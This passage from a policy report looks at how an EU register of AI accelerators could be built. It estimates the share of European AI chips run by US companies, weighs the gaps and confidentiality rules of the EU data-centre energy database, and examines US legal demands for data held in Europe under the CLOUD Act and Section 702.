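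A customer's location also does not show where the chips are. A Polish company may rent a server in Frankfurt or Virginia, and an American company may rent one in Dublin.

### Power and leased space

Data centre companies usually measure their capacity in megawatts of electrical power, which is closer to a physical count than revenue is. The European Commission puts the EU's installed capacity in 2025 at 12,400 megawatts. Its consultants combined a commercial directory of data centres with a survey and publicly known hyperscaler sites. They excluded data centres that companies run for their own use, a category that also includes most dedicated high-performance computing facilities.

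Most of this power can't be going to AI chips. At one kilowatt per H100, 12.4 gigawatts could run 12.4 million H100s, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are only 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The power figure helps estimate the size of the industry, but it doesn't give a direct estimate of AI compute.

The evidence about who will use the space is better. The three hyperscalers often lease co-location space before it opens, and the European Commission expects them to account for 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028, an increase of 12%. Their starting share was about 53% if the 12% is in percentage points, or 58% if it is a relative increase.

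This is probably the most useful available measure for a register, because it covers the space companies need for their servers and counts the tenant, rather than the landlord, as the user. It is lower than the revenue figure. But "Europe" in data centre statistics typically includes the United Kingdom, the 2028 share is a forecast, and leased space may contain any kind of server. The hyperscalers' share of AI chips could be higher than their share of space if they are buying chips faster than other tenants, or lower if specialised AI companies are buying them faster.

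### The capacity that European organisations run

European-run AI capacity is spread across public supercomputers, general cloud companies, specialised AI clouds and companies' own clusters. Many of these are missing from the market figures.

EuroHPC, a joint programme of the EU and participating countries, has funded supercomputers including Leonardo in Italy and LUMI in Finland. These machines are under European public control, and developers have used them to train AI models. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, developers then often turn to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for inference, which means running the finished model. A register would correctly count Leonardo's chips as European-run but would not show that a model trained on them now depends on American servers.

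The foundation expects demand for inference to grow and training to become relatively less important. If it is right, public supercomputers designed for training could make Europe look more independent than its AI users are.

The EU's AI factories and gigafactories would add much more public or publicly backed capacity. A gigafactory with the planned minimum of 100,000 H100 equivalents would need roughly 100 megawatts for its chips. That is less than 1% of the EU's data centre capacity, but it could be a much larger share of the EU's AI capacity. These numbers are design targets, and an inventory should include only the chips that have arrived. It should also record who runs each site, because public funding alone doesn't show who the operator is.

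Among private companies, OVHcloud, Hetzner and Exoscale are large enough to appear in the Oxford census, but they are still small next to the hyperscalers. OVHcloud's capital spending in its 2025 financial year was €361.4 million, of which €51 million went to infrastructure and networks. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 alone. At those rates, established European cloud companies are unlikely to catch up soon by buying hardware.

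Newer companies called "neoclouds" specialise in renting out AI chips. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung analysed 19 European neoclouds as a possible alternative to US providers. Copenhagen Economics' *Cloud sector Brief* (2026) takes the large investments in neoclouds such as Nscale as a sign that investors expect substantial growth. Nscale is based in the United Kingdom, which is in Europe but outside the EU. A register that classed operators only as "American" or "European" would not show that a non-EU government has authority over Nscale.

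Neoclouds may be the biggest source of error in the existing estimates. They concentrate on accelerators, so their share of Europe's AI chips could be much larger than their share of its cloud revenue. Funding announcements can't be used to work out their share of the chips, because a company may spend the money over several years or in another country. The Oxford census can't be used for this either, because it covers only nine large providers.

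Some operators are hard to assign to one nationality. The German company Deutsche Telekom and the American chip maker Nvidia have agreed to build a "sovereign" AI cloud together. France's certification scheme for sensitive data accepts joint ventures between EU companies and US cloud providers. In the Netherlands, the American company Kyndryl planned to buy Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider that works for the government. Such a sale can change servers from Dutch-run to American-run without anyone moving them, so a register would need to record the date of each change of ownership as well as the company's current headquarters.

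### A range for the US share

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things in different places:

| Measure | Area and date | US share |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for data centre space, three hyperscalers only | Europe, forecast for 2028 | 65%, up from 53% or 58% |
| Investment in AI data centre projects | World outside the US, to the third quarter of 2024 | 56% to 81% |
| Cloud revenue | Europe, 2024 | 70% to 85% |

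All three point to an American majority, but they say little about public supercomputers and private clusters in Europe. A simple calculation shows how much that could matter. Let *c* be the share of the EU's AI chips that are in commercial clouds, *u* the share of those cloud chips that US companies run, and *v* the US share of all the other chips:

US share of all AI chips = *c* × *u* + (1 − *c*) × *v*

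If US companies run 80% of the AI chips in the EU's commercial clouds and 20% of the EU's other AI chips, their total share depends on how many of the chips are in commercial clouds. It is 68% if commercial clouds hold 80% of the chips, and 50% if they hold half. None of the sources measures the portion held in commercial clouds, and the US shares of 80% and 20% are assumptions.

A reasonable range for the US share of AI chips in the EU is therefore from about half to about 85%. A figure near two-thirds is plausible, but that is a judgement based on indirect evidence. American companies probably run most of Europe's AI compute, but the claim that they run 70% of it is unsupported, because the 70% refers to cloud revenue.

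Even at the low end of the range, a register that left out US operators would miss about half of the chips, making it useless for verifying an agreement and of little value to planners. But because the market is concentrated, complete returns from Amazon, Microsoft and Google could cover a large part of the EU's stock. The remaining chips would probably take more work per chip to find, because they are spread among neoclouds, universities, public computing centres and companies with their own clusters.

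The most important missing facts are how many accelerators are in each hyperscaler region, what is in the space that co-location companies lease to tenants, and how many chips neoclouds have actually installed. The companies have records of all three. An EU body would need the power to get those records before it could replace the range with a single figure.

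## The EU energy database as a register of data centres

EU law already makes operators report on individual data centres, whatever the nationality of their parent company. The Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, set up a European database of data centres' energy and water use, and operators must file a return every year. The Commission built the database to measure sustainability, but each return also names the site's owner and operator and gives its location and installed power, which is a good part of the information a compute account needs.

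### Who has to report

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* covers every data centre with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Installed IT power demand is the sum of the nominal power demand of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms, so it excludes cooling and lighting. Member states can set a lower threshold, and Germany's is 300 kilowatts.

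At about one kilowatt per H100, a site just below the EU threshold could hold fewer than 500 of these chips. To keep 10,000 H100s out of the database by staying under the threshold, an operator would have to spread them over more than 20 sites. The threshold is therefore low enough for most uses of a compute account.

Data centres that serve only a member state's defence and civil protection do not have to submit this information, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom (2026). A commercial cloud site that rents some of its servers to a defence ministry would have to report, because it also has other customers.

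The data centre's operator must report, but the regulation's definition of an operator complicates compute accounting. A company that runs a data centre for its own needs is an "enterprise" operator. One that sells space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers is a "colocation" operator, and one that also supplies the servers is a "co-hosting" operator.

The German property company files the return for the Frankfurt hall because it is a colocation operator. The US provider is only a "colocation customer", and the form has no field for customers' names. The database would show a German owner and a German operator, but not the American company that controls every server in the hall. If the provider had built its own hall there, it would have had to report under its own name. Because hyperscalers lease so much of their space, a large part of US-run capacity could be listed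 without the US provider's name.

Colocation operators may collect figures from their customers, if necessary through what the regulation calls "an anonymous internal reporting mechanism". Anonymity protects the customers' commercial secrets, but the operator may not know which customer supplied which figure.

### A return from Saint-Denis

The Directive also requires owners and operators to publish information about their data centres, except for trade secrets, and some have put complete returns online. Verizon's *Information on the reporting data centre* covers a site in Saint-Denis, just north of Paris, for the calendar year 2025. Its main entries are:

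| Field | Verizon's entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | SAS Parc de la Plaine |
| Operator | Verizon France SAS |
| Type | Colocation |
| Start of operation | July 2017 |
| Installed IT power | 764 kW |
| Computer room floor area | 1,430 m² |
| Total electricity, without backup generators | 10,943,936 kWh |
| Electricity used by IT equipment | 6,690,976 kWh |
| Server capacity | N/A |
| Storage capacity | N/A |

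The separate lines for owner and operator usefully show that an American company can run a site that someone else owns. However, the operator named is Verizon's French subsidiary, and the form doesn't ask for the parent company. A subsidiary with a less familiar name would be hard to recognise as American.

A note to the return divides the installed power into about 506 kilowatts for customers and 258 for Verizon itself. About two-thirds of this power is therefore for customers whom the return doesn't name. The form did not require this split, so other operators may not provide it.

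The figures also show that a return is hard to check without other evidence. Dividing the electricity used by IT equipment by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 763.8 kilowatts, exactly the installed IT power Verizon reported. Servers rarely draw their full nominal power for every hour of a year, so Verizon probably calculated one of these figures from the other. If so, their agreement doesn't confirm either one. According to a second note, the total electricity figure was corrected on 10 February 2025, when most of the year it covers was still to come. The note, or perhaps the figure, may have been carried over from the previous year's return.

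Even an accurate return would be a poor record of stock, because an operator whose installed power changes during the year reports a weighted average. If a company installed 10 megawatts of AI servers on 1 October, they would add only about 2.5 megawatts to that year's figure, although all of them would be running in December. Returns are due by 15 May and cover the previous calendar year, so servers that arrive in January 2026 need not appear until May 2027. An annual average provides none of the figures needed for a material balance like Euratom's.

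Operators that can't determine their installed power may instead report the "rated" IT load, which is the most the building's power and cooling systems can support. A hall designed for 20 megawatts but holding 8 megawatts of servers could therefore appear as either 8 or 20. The operator has to state which measure it used, so the Commission can at least tell the two apart.

### A measure of servers that misses accelerators

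Server capacity, which Verizon left as "N/A", is the only indicator in the database meant to measure computing directly. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2024) define it as the sum of the "SERT active state performance" of all servers. SERT, the Server Efficiency Rating Tool, is a standard test that runs tasks on a server and scores how much work the server does.

Instead of running the test themselves, operators can take the score from the manufacturer, estimate it from similar servers, or look it up in a table of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. The definition doesn't mention accelerators.

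Suppose two data centres each have 1,000 servers with the same two CPUs per server, but each server in the first also has eight H100s. If both operators use the table of CPUs, they will report the same server capacity, although the first data centre has 8,000 AI chips and the second has none.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by the consultancy EY and two partners, acknowledges that the measure may have been too loosely defined to reflect what servers with GPUs can do.

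A better test would solve only part of the problem, because the indicator adds the scores of all servers into one number. A site could reach the same number with many old chips or a few new ones. A chip register would need to record how many accelerators of each model a site has.

The figure can also leave out much of a site's equipment. Operators need only include servers installed after the regulation entered into force in June 2024. A company that filled a hall with H100s in 2023 could leave them all out, even if the test measured accelerators perfectly. Colocation operators may also extrapolate from servers that account for at least 90% of the new servers' power demand.

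### How many sites reported

The first reporting round covered 2023. By 20 June 2025, the database had usable returns from 770 data centres, according to the European Commission's assessment. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) describes these as 36% of eligible sites. The assessment puts them at 35% of an estimated 2,199 data centres in the EU, but that total includes sites too small to have to report, so it does not support the word "eligible".

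Nobody seems to know how many of the EU's estimated 2,199 data centres are above 500 kilowatts. Only 608 of the 770 returns came from sites known to be that large. The reporting rate would be 28% if all 2,199 data centres were above the threshold, and 55% if half were. The estimate of 2,199 is also uncertain, because it relies mainly on a commercial directory to which operators submit their sites voluntarily.

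Reporting varied greatly between countries:

| Member state | Estimated sites | Sites that reported | Share | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 121 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 131 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 107 |
| Poland | 87 | 36 | 41% | 51 |
| Finland | 72 | 25 | 35% | 47 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 123 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 105 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 155 |
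| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 96 |
| Portugal | 87 | 4 | 5% | 83 |
| Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia | 173 | 0 | 0% | 173 |
| Other 11 member states | 299 | 62 | 21% | 237 |

Estonia sent figures for three sites, but as ranges, which the consultants could not use. The six countries without usable returns account for only 12% of the missing sites. Many more of the missing sites are in large markets, so the register would still be far from complete if the absent governments took part. Germany's lead is partly due to its lower threshold, which brings in smaller sites.

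The assessment attributes much of the gap to ordinary administrative problems. Germany and the Netherlands missed the deadline, and Ireland struggled to set up the systems it needed. Colocation operators often lacked access to their customers' data or had promised to keep it confidential. At a workshop on the scheme, three-quarters of the 71 respondents rated reporting as difficult or fairly difficult. All of this could improve in a later round, so the first-round figures shouldn't be taken as the most the system can achieve.

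The EU has no comprehensive list of data centre operators. The Commission and national authorities can send reminders to the operators they know about, but they can't easily pursue the others. A body keeping a chip register would have the same difficulty and need another source, such as grid connection records, to find the missing sites.

The returns that did arrive contain many errors. Schmidt and Joyner report that the Commission considered 80% of the data accurate and reliable. The assessment puts the share of sites with reliable figures at 76.8%, but it lists 151 suspect sites out of 770, which would leave 80%. It also lists 183 suspect entries under a single test, more than its total for all tests, so both percentages are uncertain.

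"Reliable" here means plausible. The consultants looked for values that contradicted each other or fell outside a reasonable range, but had no independent count of the equipment. One test compared each site's installed power in kilowatts with its annual electricity use in kilowatt-hours. A site passed if the second number was at least as large as the first, which is equivalent to running at full power for one hour a year. Almost 3% of the entries still failed.

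Some of the remaining errors could be large enough to change the totals. The assessment gives an average installed IT power of about 17 megawatts per site, which would mean roughly 13,000 megawatts for 770 sites, but its stated total is 3,739 megawatts. The median was only 1,287 kilowatts. If one site of that size entered its power in watts instead of kilowatts, the error would add almost 1,300 megawatts to the total. The French total also looks odd, because French sites reported 38% more installed power than German ones but used only about half as much electricity.

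The reported 3,739 megawatts is about 30% of the 12,400 megawatts of data centre capacity that the Commission estimates the EU had in 2025. The returns describe 2023, when capacity was smaller, so coverage was probably higher than 30%, though it was still far from complete.

### Whether US companies report less

No public evidence shows that US companies report less than others. The consultants received anonymised data without the names of owners or operators, so they could break down the returns by country, size and type of data centre but not by company.

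Ireland's reporting rate of 15% does not show that US technology companies, which run large data centres there, failed to report. Irish authorities had trouble collecting the data, and sites that European companies run in Ireland may be missing too. The assessment lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Meta as contributing stakeholders, which shows that they engaged with the study but not that they filed returns for their sites. Verizon's return shows only that one American company reported on one site.

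The Commission could investigate this because it has the operators' names. It would need to match each operator to its parent company and compare the matched sites with a list of those that American companies are known to run. The comparison would cover only data centres that these companies operate as a whole. It would miss the servers they keep in leased halls, which are listed under the landlords' names.

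### How the confidentiality clause became law

Under Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation, the database publishes only totals and averages for each member state and for the EU. The Commission and member states must keep all information about individual data centres confidential. The article classifies this information in advance as affecting the operators' and owners' commercial interests, which makes it much harder to obtain through a freedom of information request.

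Schmidt and Joyner traced the clause to the technology industry. Under a draft from December 2023, the data would be "published in aggregated form". In early 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed adding the same article, which classified all information on individual sites as confidential. The version the Commission published in March 2024 contained it almost word for word.

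The Commission told the journalists that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An anonymous EU official said that the Commission had received many comments on the subject and, as usual, adopted a text reflecting them. Both accounts can be true, since the December draft already limited publication to aggregates and the new article extended this into a general protection against requests for individual records. A Microsoft spokesperson said that the company supported greater transparency around data centres and was taking steps to increase it while protecting confidential business information. DigitalEurope did not reply.

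Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could breach EU transparency rules. Several pointed to the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. This objection seems strong for water and electricity use, which affect people living near a site. It would be weaker for a list of the chips in each building, which is less clearly environmental information and could help someone plan a theft or an attack.

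According to people familiar with the Commission's thinking, officials feared that operators would stop reporting if the data became public. Most sites failed to report even with the confidentiality clause in place, but nobody knows how many would have reported without it, so it is unclear whether the officials were right.

In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Environment Commissioner, Jessika Roswall, to delete what they called "Microsoft's amendment". According to *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026), the Commission was revising the regulation at the time and had signalled that it would keep the clause largely intact.

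The Commission's spring draft made an exception to the confidentiality clause only for information on a new public label, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026). The Commission published a revised draft on 2 July, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), and adopted the regulation on 21 September. InfoCom reports that the adopted version keeps everything about an individual site confidential except what the label shows, and that the label won't show the site's total electricity use. Parliament and the Council have two months to object before the regulation can enter into force.

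The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. They will grade each site's power usage effectiveness, the ratio of its total energy use to the energy its IT equipment uses. The best grade requires a ratio of 1.15 or less, and the worst applies above 1.9, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). Verizon's site in Saint-Denis had a ratio of 1.64. The ratio is useful for comparing efficiency but doesn't measure computing capacity, so a site with 500 accelerators could have the same grade as one with 50,000.

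The spring draft would also have dropped the data traffic indicators and further relaxed the rules for colocation operators. Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026) describes new indicators for nuclear energy as the main change between the draft and the final version, so the final version probably keeps these amendments. If it does, the Commission will know less about leased halls, where the existing form is already weakest. But the draft also gave member states the option to carry out market surveillance, which could improve checks on what operators report.

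### What the regulator can see

The Commission has access to everything operators submit, including who owns and operates each reporting site and how much power its equipment needs. Article 5 keeps these details from the public, but each member state can see the returns from its own territory. According to the preamble, the data should support planning by the Commission and member states, so using it to study the EU's computing capacity seems consistent with the regulation's purpose. A separate accounting body would probably need its own right of access.

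Confidential accounts can still be credible. Euratom also protects operators' commercial secrets, but its inspectors check the records against the material in the plant. The energy database has no comparable inspections, and at the time of the assessment its software did not even have automated checks for implausible entries. Outsiders could do some of the checking if they had the data. A local journalist might notice that a large new data centre was missing, or a researcher might compare a site's reported power with its grid connection. By keeping individual returns secret, the EU has given up these outside checks without yet replacing them with official ones.

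Removing the clause, however, would not reveal how many accelerators are in Europe. Operators never had to report that number, so the Commission doesn't have it.

### From megawatts to accelerators

The best the Commission could do with the existing returns is to estimate chips from installed power. It would need to assume what share of a site's power goes to AI servers and how much power each accelerator needs, including its part of the server and network:

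number of accelerators = installed IT power × AI share ÷ power per accelerator

Both columns below are for a site with 100 megawatts of installed IT power. The second column of the table uses one kilowatt per H100 equivalent, the ratio implied by Koopmanschap and Barten's satellite figures. The third assumes 1.5 kilowatts instead, to test how much the ratio matters.

| AI share of IT power | Accelerators at 1 kW each | Accelerators at 1.5 kW each |
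|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| 40% | 40,000 | 26,700 |
| 60% | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| 80% | 80,000 | 53,300 |

If each accelerator draws one kilowatt, the site could have from 20,000 to 80,000 of them. The power figure would be the same in every case, so a more accurate electricity meter would not narrow this fourfold range. If the power per accelerator is also uncertain, the range becomes sixfold, from 13,300 to 80,000.

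A planner might be able to accept this for the EU as a whole if surveys gave a reasonable average for the AI share, but an inspector verifying an international agreement could not. The lowest and highest estimates in the second column differ by 60,000 chips at a single site, and a few thousand would be enough for the large-scale use that Baker and colleagues have in mind.

Other fields in the returns could help an authority decide which sites to inspect first for AI chips, but not determine how many chips are there. AI servers use a lot of power in a small space, so a site with unusually high power per square metre of computer room is more likely to contain them. Verizon's Saint-Denis site has about 0.5 kilowatts per square metre, and a hall with ten times that density would be worth checking. But the figure is an average for the whole site, so a small AI cluster among ordinary servers could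 go unnoticed. About 12% of sites also reported power densities that the consultants considered unreliable, many of them zero or close to it.

Adding a few fields to the reporting form would help more than improving the formula. Colocation operators could name every customer above a set amount of power, and whoever controls the servers could report the number of accelerators of each model on 31 December, the date the form already uses for server capacity. Colocation customers would need their own duty to report, since operators often can't see what their customers have installed. The Commission might be able to justify counting accelerators as a correction to its faulty server measure, but recording the parent company's nationality has little to do with energy efficiency and would probably need a different legal basis. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, under which the Commission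 would monitor computing capacity, is a more natural place for both requirements. Someone would still have to check the new entries on site.

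## US legal demands for data held in European data centres

An EU body that counts AI chips would depend on records from American cloud providers, and US officials can already order those companies to hand over data they keep in Europe. The main US laws are the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers criminal investigations, and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which covers foreign intelligence. European politicians mostly worry about how these laws affect customers' files. For a chip register, it also matters whether US authorities could get the underlying records and whether any US law could stop a provider from showing them to a European inspector.

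### How emails in Dublin led to the CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act grew out of a drug investigation. In December 2013, a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on when service providers must give customers' data to the government. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were stored in Dublin. It argued that a US warrant had no force in Ireland and that prosecutors should ask the Irish authorities for help under a US-Irish treaty.

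The magistrate judge ruled against Microsoft in 2014, reasoning that this kind of warrant worked partly like a subpoena, which requires a company to produce documents it controls, wherever they are stored. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2016 because the 1986 law did not clearly apply abroad. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. Before it ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act as part of a spending bill that became law on 23 March 2018 (ActuIA). Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the Act, and the Court declared the original dispute moot.

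The new law settled the point in the government's favour by requiring providers to produce customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Control, the broadest of the three terms, generally means a legal right to obtain the data, though some courts also accept a practical ability to do so. If the US provider's German subsidiary held the files in the Frankfurt hall but engineers in Seattle could retrieve them, a court would very likely find that the parent company controlled the files.

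The test depends on whether US courts have jurisdiction over the provider, so a European cloud company with enough business in the United States could receive the same order as an American one.

### One criminal demand, step by step

Suppose a US prosecutor suspects that an employee of the French developer in Frankfurt stole trade secrets from an American company, and believes the stolen files are on the servers the developer rents.

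The legal standard a prosecutor must meet depends on the type of record. To get the files themselves, prosecutors in practice obtain a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. For other customer records, such as logs of which servers the customer used, prosecutors need only a court order. To get one, they must offer specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to the investigation, which is a lower standard than probable cause. A subpoena, which needs no judge's advance approval, is enough for the customer's name, payment details, and session times and lengths.

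The prosecutor then serves the demand on the provider in the United States and does not have to notify Germany or France. A court can also forbid the provider to tell anyone about it, including the customer, if the court has reason to believe that notice would lead someone to destroy evidence, flee or intimidate witnesses, or would otherwise seriously harm the investigation.

The CLOUD Act gives a provider 14 days to challenge a demand through a special procedure. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and that disclosure risks breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. A government qualifies only if it has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia were the first to conclude one. The EU opened talks in 2019, but without an agreement in force, a provider cannot base this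 kind of challenge on a conflict with EU law. The procedure also covers only demands for content, so a provider could not use it to protect usage logs.

The provider can still rely on comity, an older doctrine under which US courts weigh the interests of foreign countries. If it loses and refuses to comply with the demand, the court can hold it in contempt and impose fines that grow every day.

### Intelligence collection under Section 702

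Section 702 lets US agencies collect the communications of non-Americans whom they reasonably believe to be outside the United States. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves yearly certifications that set the scope of collection, but no judge approves the individual targets. The agencies then send directives to providers, which must cooperate and keep their cooperation secret.

A target doesn't have to be a criminal suspect. An EU official working on technology policy could be one if an agency expected the official's messages to contain foreign intelligence. In 2024, Congress extended the law to most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. That wording could cover an American company that leases out data centre space, even if its tenants own all the servers.

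Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The law allows existing certifications to run until they expire, and providers must still comply with them. The day before the lapse, the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports.

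The current Section 702 authority runs until 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. In testimony reported by the same newsletter, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the law's lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted Congress to renew it soon so that internet companies would not start refusing to comply. Supporters hope to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not settled this by 18 November. The lapse has therefore given European customers little protection so far.

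Executive Order 12333 governs what US agencies collect by their own means. It does not itself oblige a company to hand over data, although a summary by the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, groups it with both laws as a means of forcing providers to do so.

### What providers have told the French parliament

Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement on 10 June 2025 (date from the Sénat's *Convocation*, 2025). According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, the senators asked about data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, which buys services for schools, town halls and other public bodies. All About Industries reports that Carniaux said under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. He added that this had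 never happened.

His answer attracted a lot of attention in Europe, but it followed from the CLOUD Act. No provider under US jurisdiction could honestly give an unconditional guarantee for data it can retrieve.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) faced similar questions, also under oath, at a hearing on 13 May 2026. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records what each said about past disclosures:

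| Company | Statement on disclosures |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | It had never given foreign authorities data from a French public-sector customer. For private companies, it knew of one case in three years. |
| AWS | No request had led it to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. |
| Google | Its transparency report gives FISA requests as a range from 0 to 500, and its French staff knew nothing more precise. |

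These statements suggest that US authorities rarely obtain European organisations' data through the companies' formal procedures, but they are incomplete. Microsoft did not identify the country or the law involved in its one case. The statement in AWS's reports covers only content stored outside the United States, not usage logs. Google's range could mean anything from no requests to several hundred, and one request can cover many accounts.

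AWS's Arnaud David said its reports covered every type of request, including those US agencies want kept secret. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the hearing, later said he did not see how a company could report an exact count when some requests are secret. Nobody outside AWS and the US government can easily check David's statement.

Google said that it receives almost 15,000 government requests for data a year in France and answers about 80% of them, or 12,000. When it doesn't answer, this is mostly because the content no longer exists, the user has closed the account, or the request contains mistakes. Large providers routinely hand data to governments, and much of this doesn't involve the US government.

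Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked repeatedly whether the companies would obey a US order once they had exhausted their appeals. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said that Microsoft challenges such demands in court and had won a case over a FISA order. David called the question hypothetical. Google's Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes answered most directly, saying that his company cooperates with judges, including American ones.

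De Bilbao also told the inquiry that access to content under the CLOUD Act requires a judge, probable cause and a serious crime. She was broadly right about the first two, but the serious-crime requirement applies to foreign governments' requests under CLOUD Act agreements, not to ordinary US warrants.

### Europe's counter-rules

Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. A provider may still be able to comply lawfully without such an agreement, because the article leaves open the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad. A company that transfers data unlawfully risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

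Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with EU or national law. If no international agreement covers a demand, a provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the demand to be specific, reasoned and proportionate, and lets a court review the provider's objections. That court must also have the power to consider interests that EU law protects.

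A US criminal warrant might meet these conditions, since a judge issues it for particular data and the provider can challenge it. A Section 702 directive is less likely to meet them, because the court approves a whole programme rather than individual targets. Even when a demand meets the conditions, the provider must disclose as little as the demand permits. It must also tell the customer before disclosing the data, unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

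The EU now claims a similar reach for its own investigators. Under the e-evidence regulation, applicable since 18 August 2026, an authority in one member state can order a cloud provider that offers services in the EU to produce evidence for a criminal case, wherever the data is stored. The provider normally has ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. If it objects that complying would break a non-EU country's law, a court in the issuing member state weighs the conflict and can still uphold the order.

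De Bilbao cited the e-evidence regulation as a sign that democracies are converging in their approach to serious crime. The comparison is fair for criminal evidence, and it weakens any European argument that a state should never demand data stored abroad. But it doesn't justify Section 702, which has no equivalent in the regulation. An EU accounting body also couldn't use the regulation to demand an inventory, because orders under it are for criminal proceedings.

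### When a provider cannot obey both

A provider that receives a US demand for data held in Frankfurt would first try to avoid a conflict between US and EU law. It could ask the prosecutor to approach the French developer instead, or to use a legal assistance treaty. It could ask the relevant national authority for an opinion under Article 32 of the Data Act. It could also look for a ground on which the GDPR permits the transfer, and ask the US court to narrow the demand. If none of this worked, it would have to break either US or EU law.

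American courts have been willing to make companies choose between obeying a US order and obeying foreign law. In 1987, in a case against two French aircraft makers, the Supreme Court held that a French law forbidding companies to send certain evidence abroad did not remove a US court's power to order them to produce it. In 1984, a federal appeals court upheld a contempt fine of $1.825 million against the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank that had been slow to produce records protected by secrecy laws at its Caribbean branches.

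European penalties can still affect the outcome because US courts, when weighing comity, consider how likely the company is to be punished abroad. A provider has a stronger argument against disclosure if European regulators regularly fine companies for unlawful disclosures than if they don't enforce the penalty.

Microsoft says its contracts with European customers commit it to respecting EU law in all cases. De Bilbao said that Microsoft must comply with the laws of every state where it operates. Microsoft can do both only as long as those laws are compatible with EU law.

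### Content, usage logs and inventories

These laws affect the records of the Frankfurt hall in different ways:

| Record | Example | How US authorities could get it from the provider | Main EU restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer content | The French developer's training data and model | A warrant, or possibly a Section 702 directive | GDPR for personal data, Data Act for the rest |
| Usage logs | Which customer rented how many accelerators, and when | A court order, or a subpoena for basic details | GDPR for personal data, Data Act for the rest |
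| Hardware inventory | The model, serial number and location of each accelerator | An ordinary subpoena for business records | Possibly the Data Act, for copies held in the EU |

A register of chips would need an inventory and perhaps some usage logs, but not customer content. US authorities can obtain such records more easily than customer content, which US law protects most. In the Microsoft Ireland case, Microsoft handed over the account records at the start but fought for years over the emails.

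The CLOUD Act mostly does not apply to a provider's inventory, because an inventory is not a record about a customer. This does not protect the inventory from US demands, since grand juries could subpoena companies' foreign business records long before the Act was passed in 2018, as they did with the Bank of Nova Scotia. If the provider keeps its worldwide inventory in Seattle, US authorities would not need to demand data held abroad.

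Article 32 of the Data Act would offer limited help against US demands for a cloud provider's own hardware inventory. It covers non-personal data held in the EU, which might include that inventory, but its main purpose is to protect customers, and it would not cover a copy already held in Seattle. The US government is therefore probably in a better legal position than any EU body to find out how many accelerators American companies have in Europe.

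### Whether the register itself would be safe

A complete register would cover European cloud companies and public computing centres as well as American providers, so it would contain information that US authorities could not get from those providers alone. The EU body's choice of where to store the register would therefore matter a great deal.

If the EU body kept the register on its own servers, a US court would have little practical power to obtain it, and American officials would have to ask for it or try to collect it secretly. If the body used an American provider's cloud instead, the US government could use a warrant or a Section 702 directive to obtain everyone's returns from the provider. The body's emails with companies would be exposed in the same way if it used an American email service. A 2022 executive order forbids US signals intelligence agencies from collecting foreign trade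 secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but a president can revoke it.

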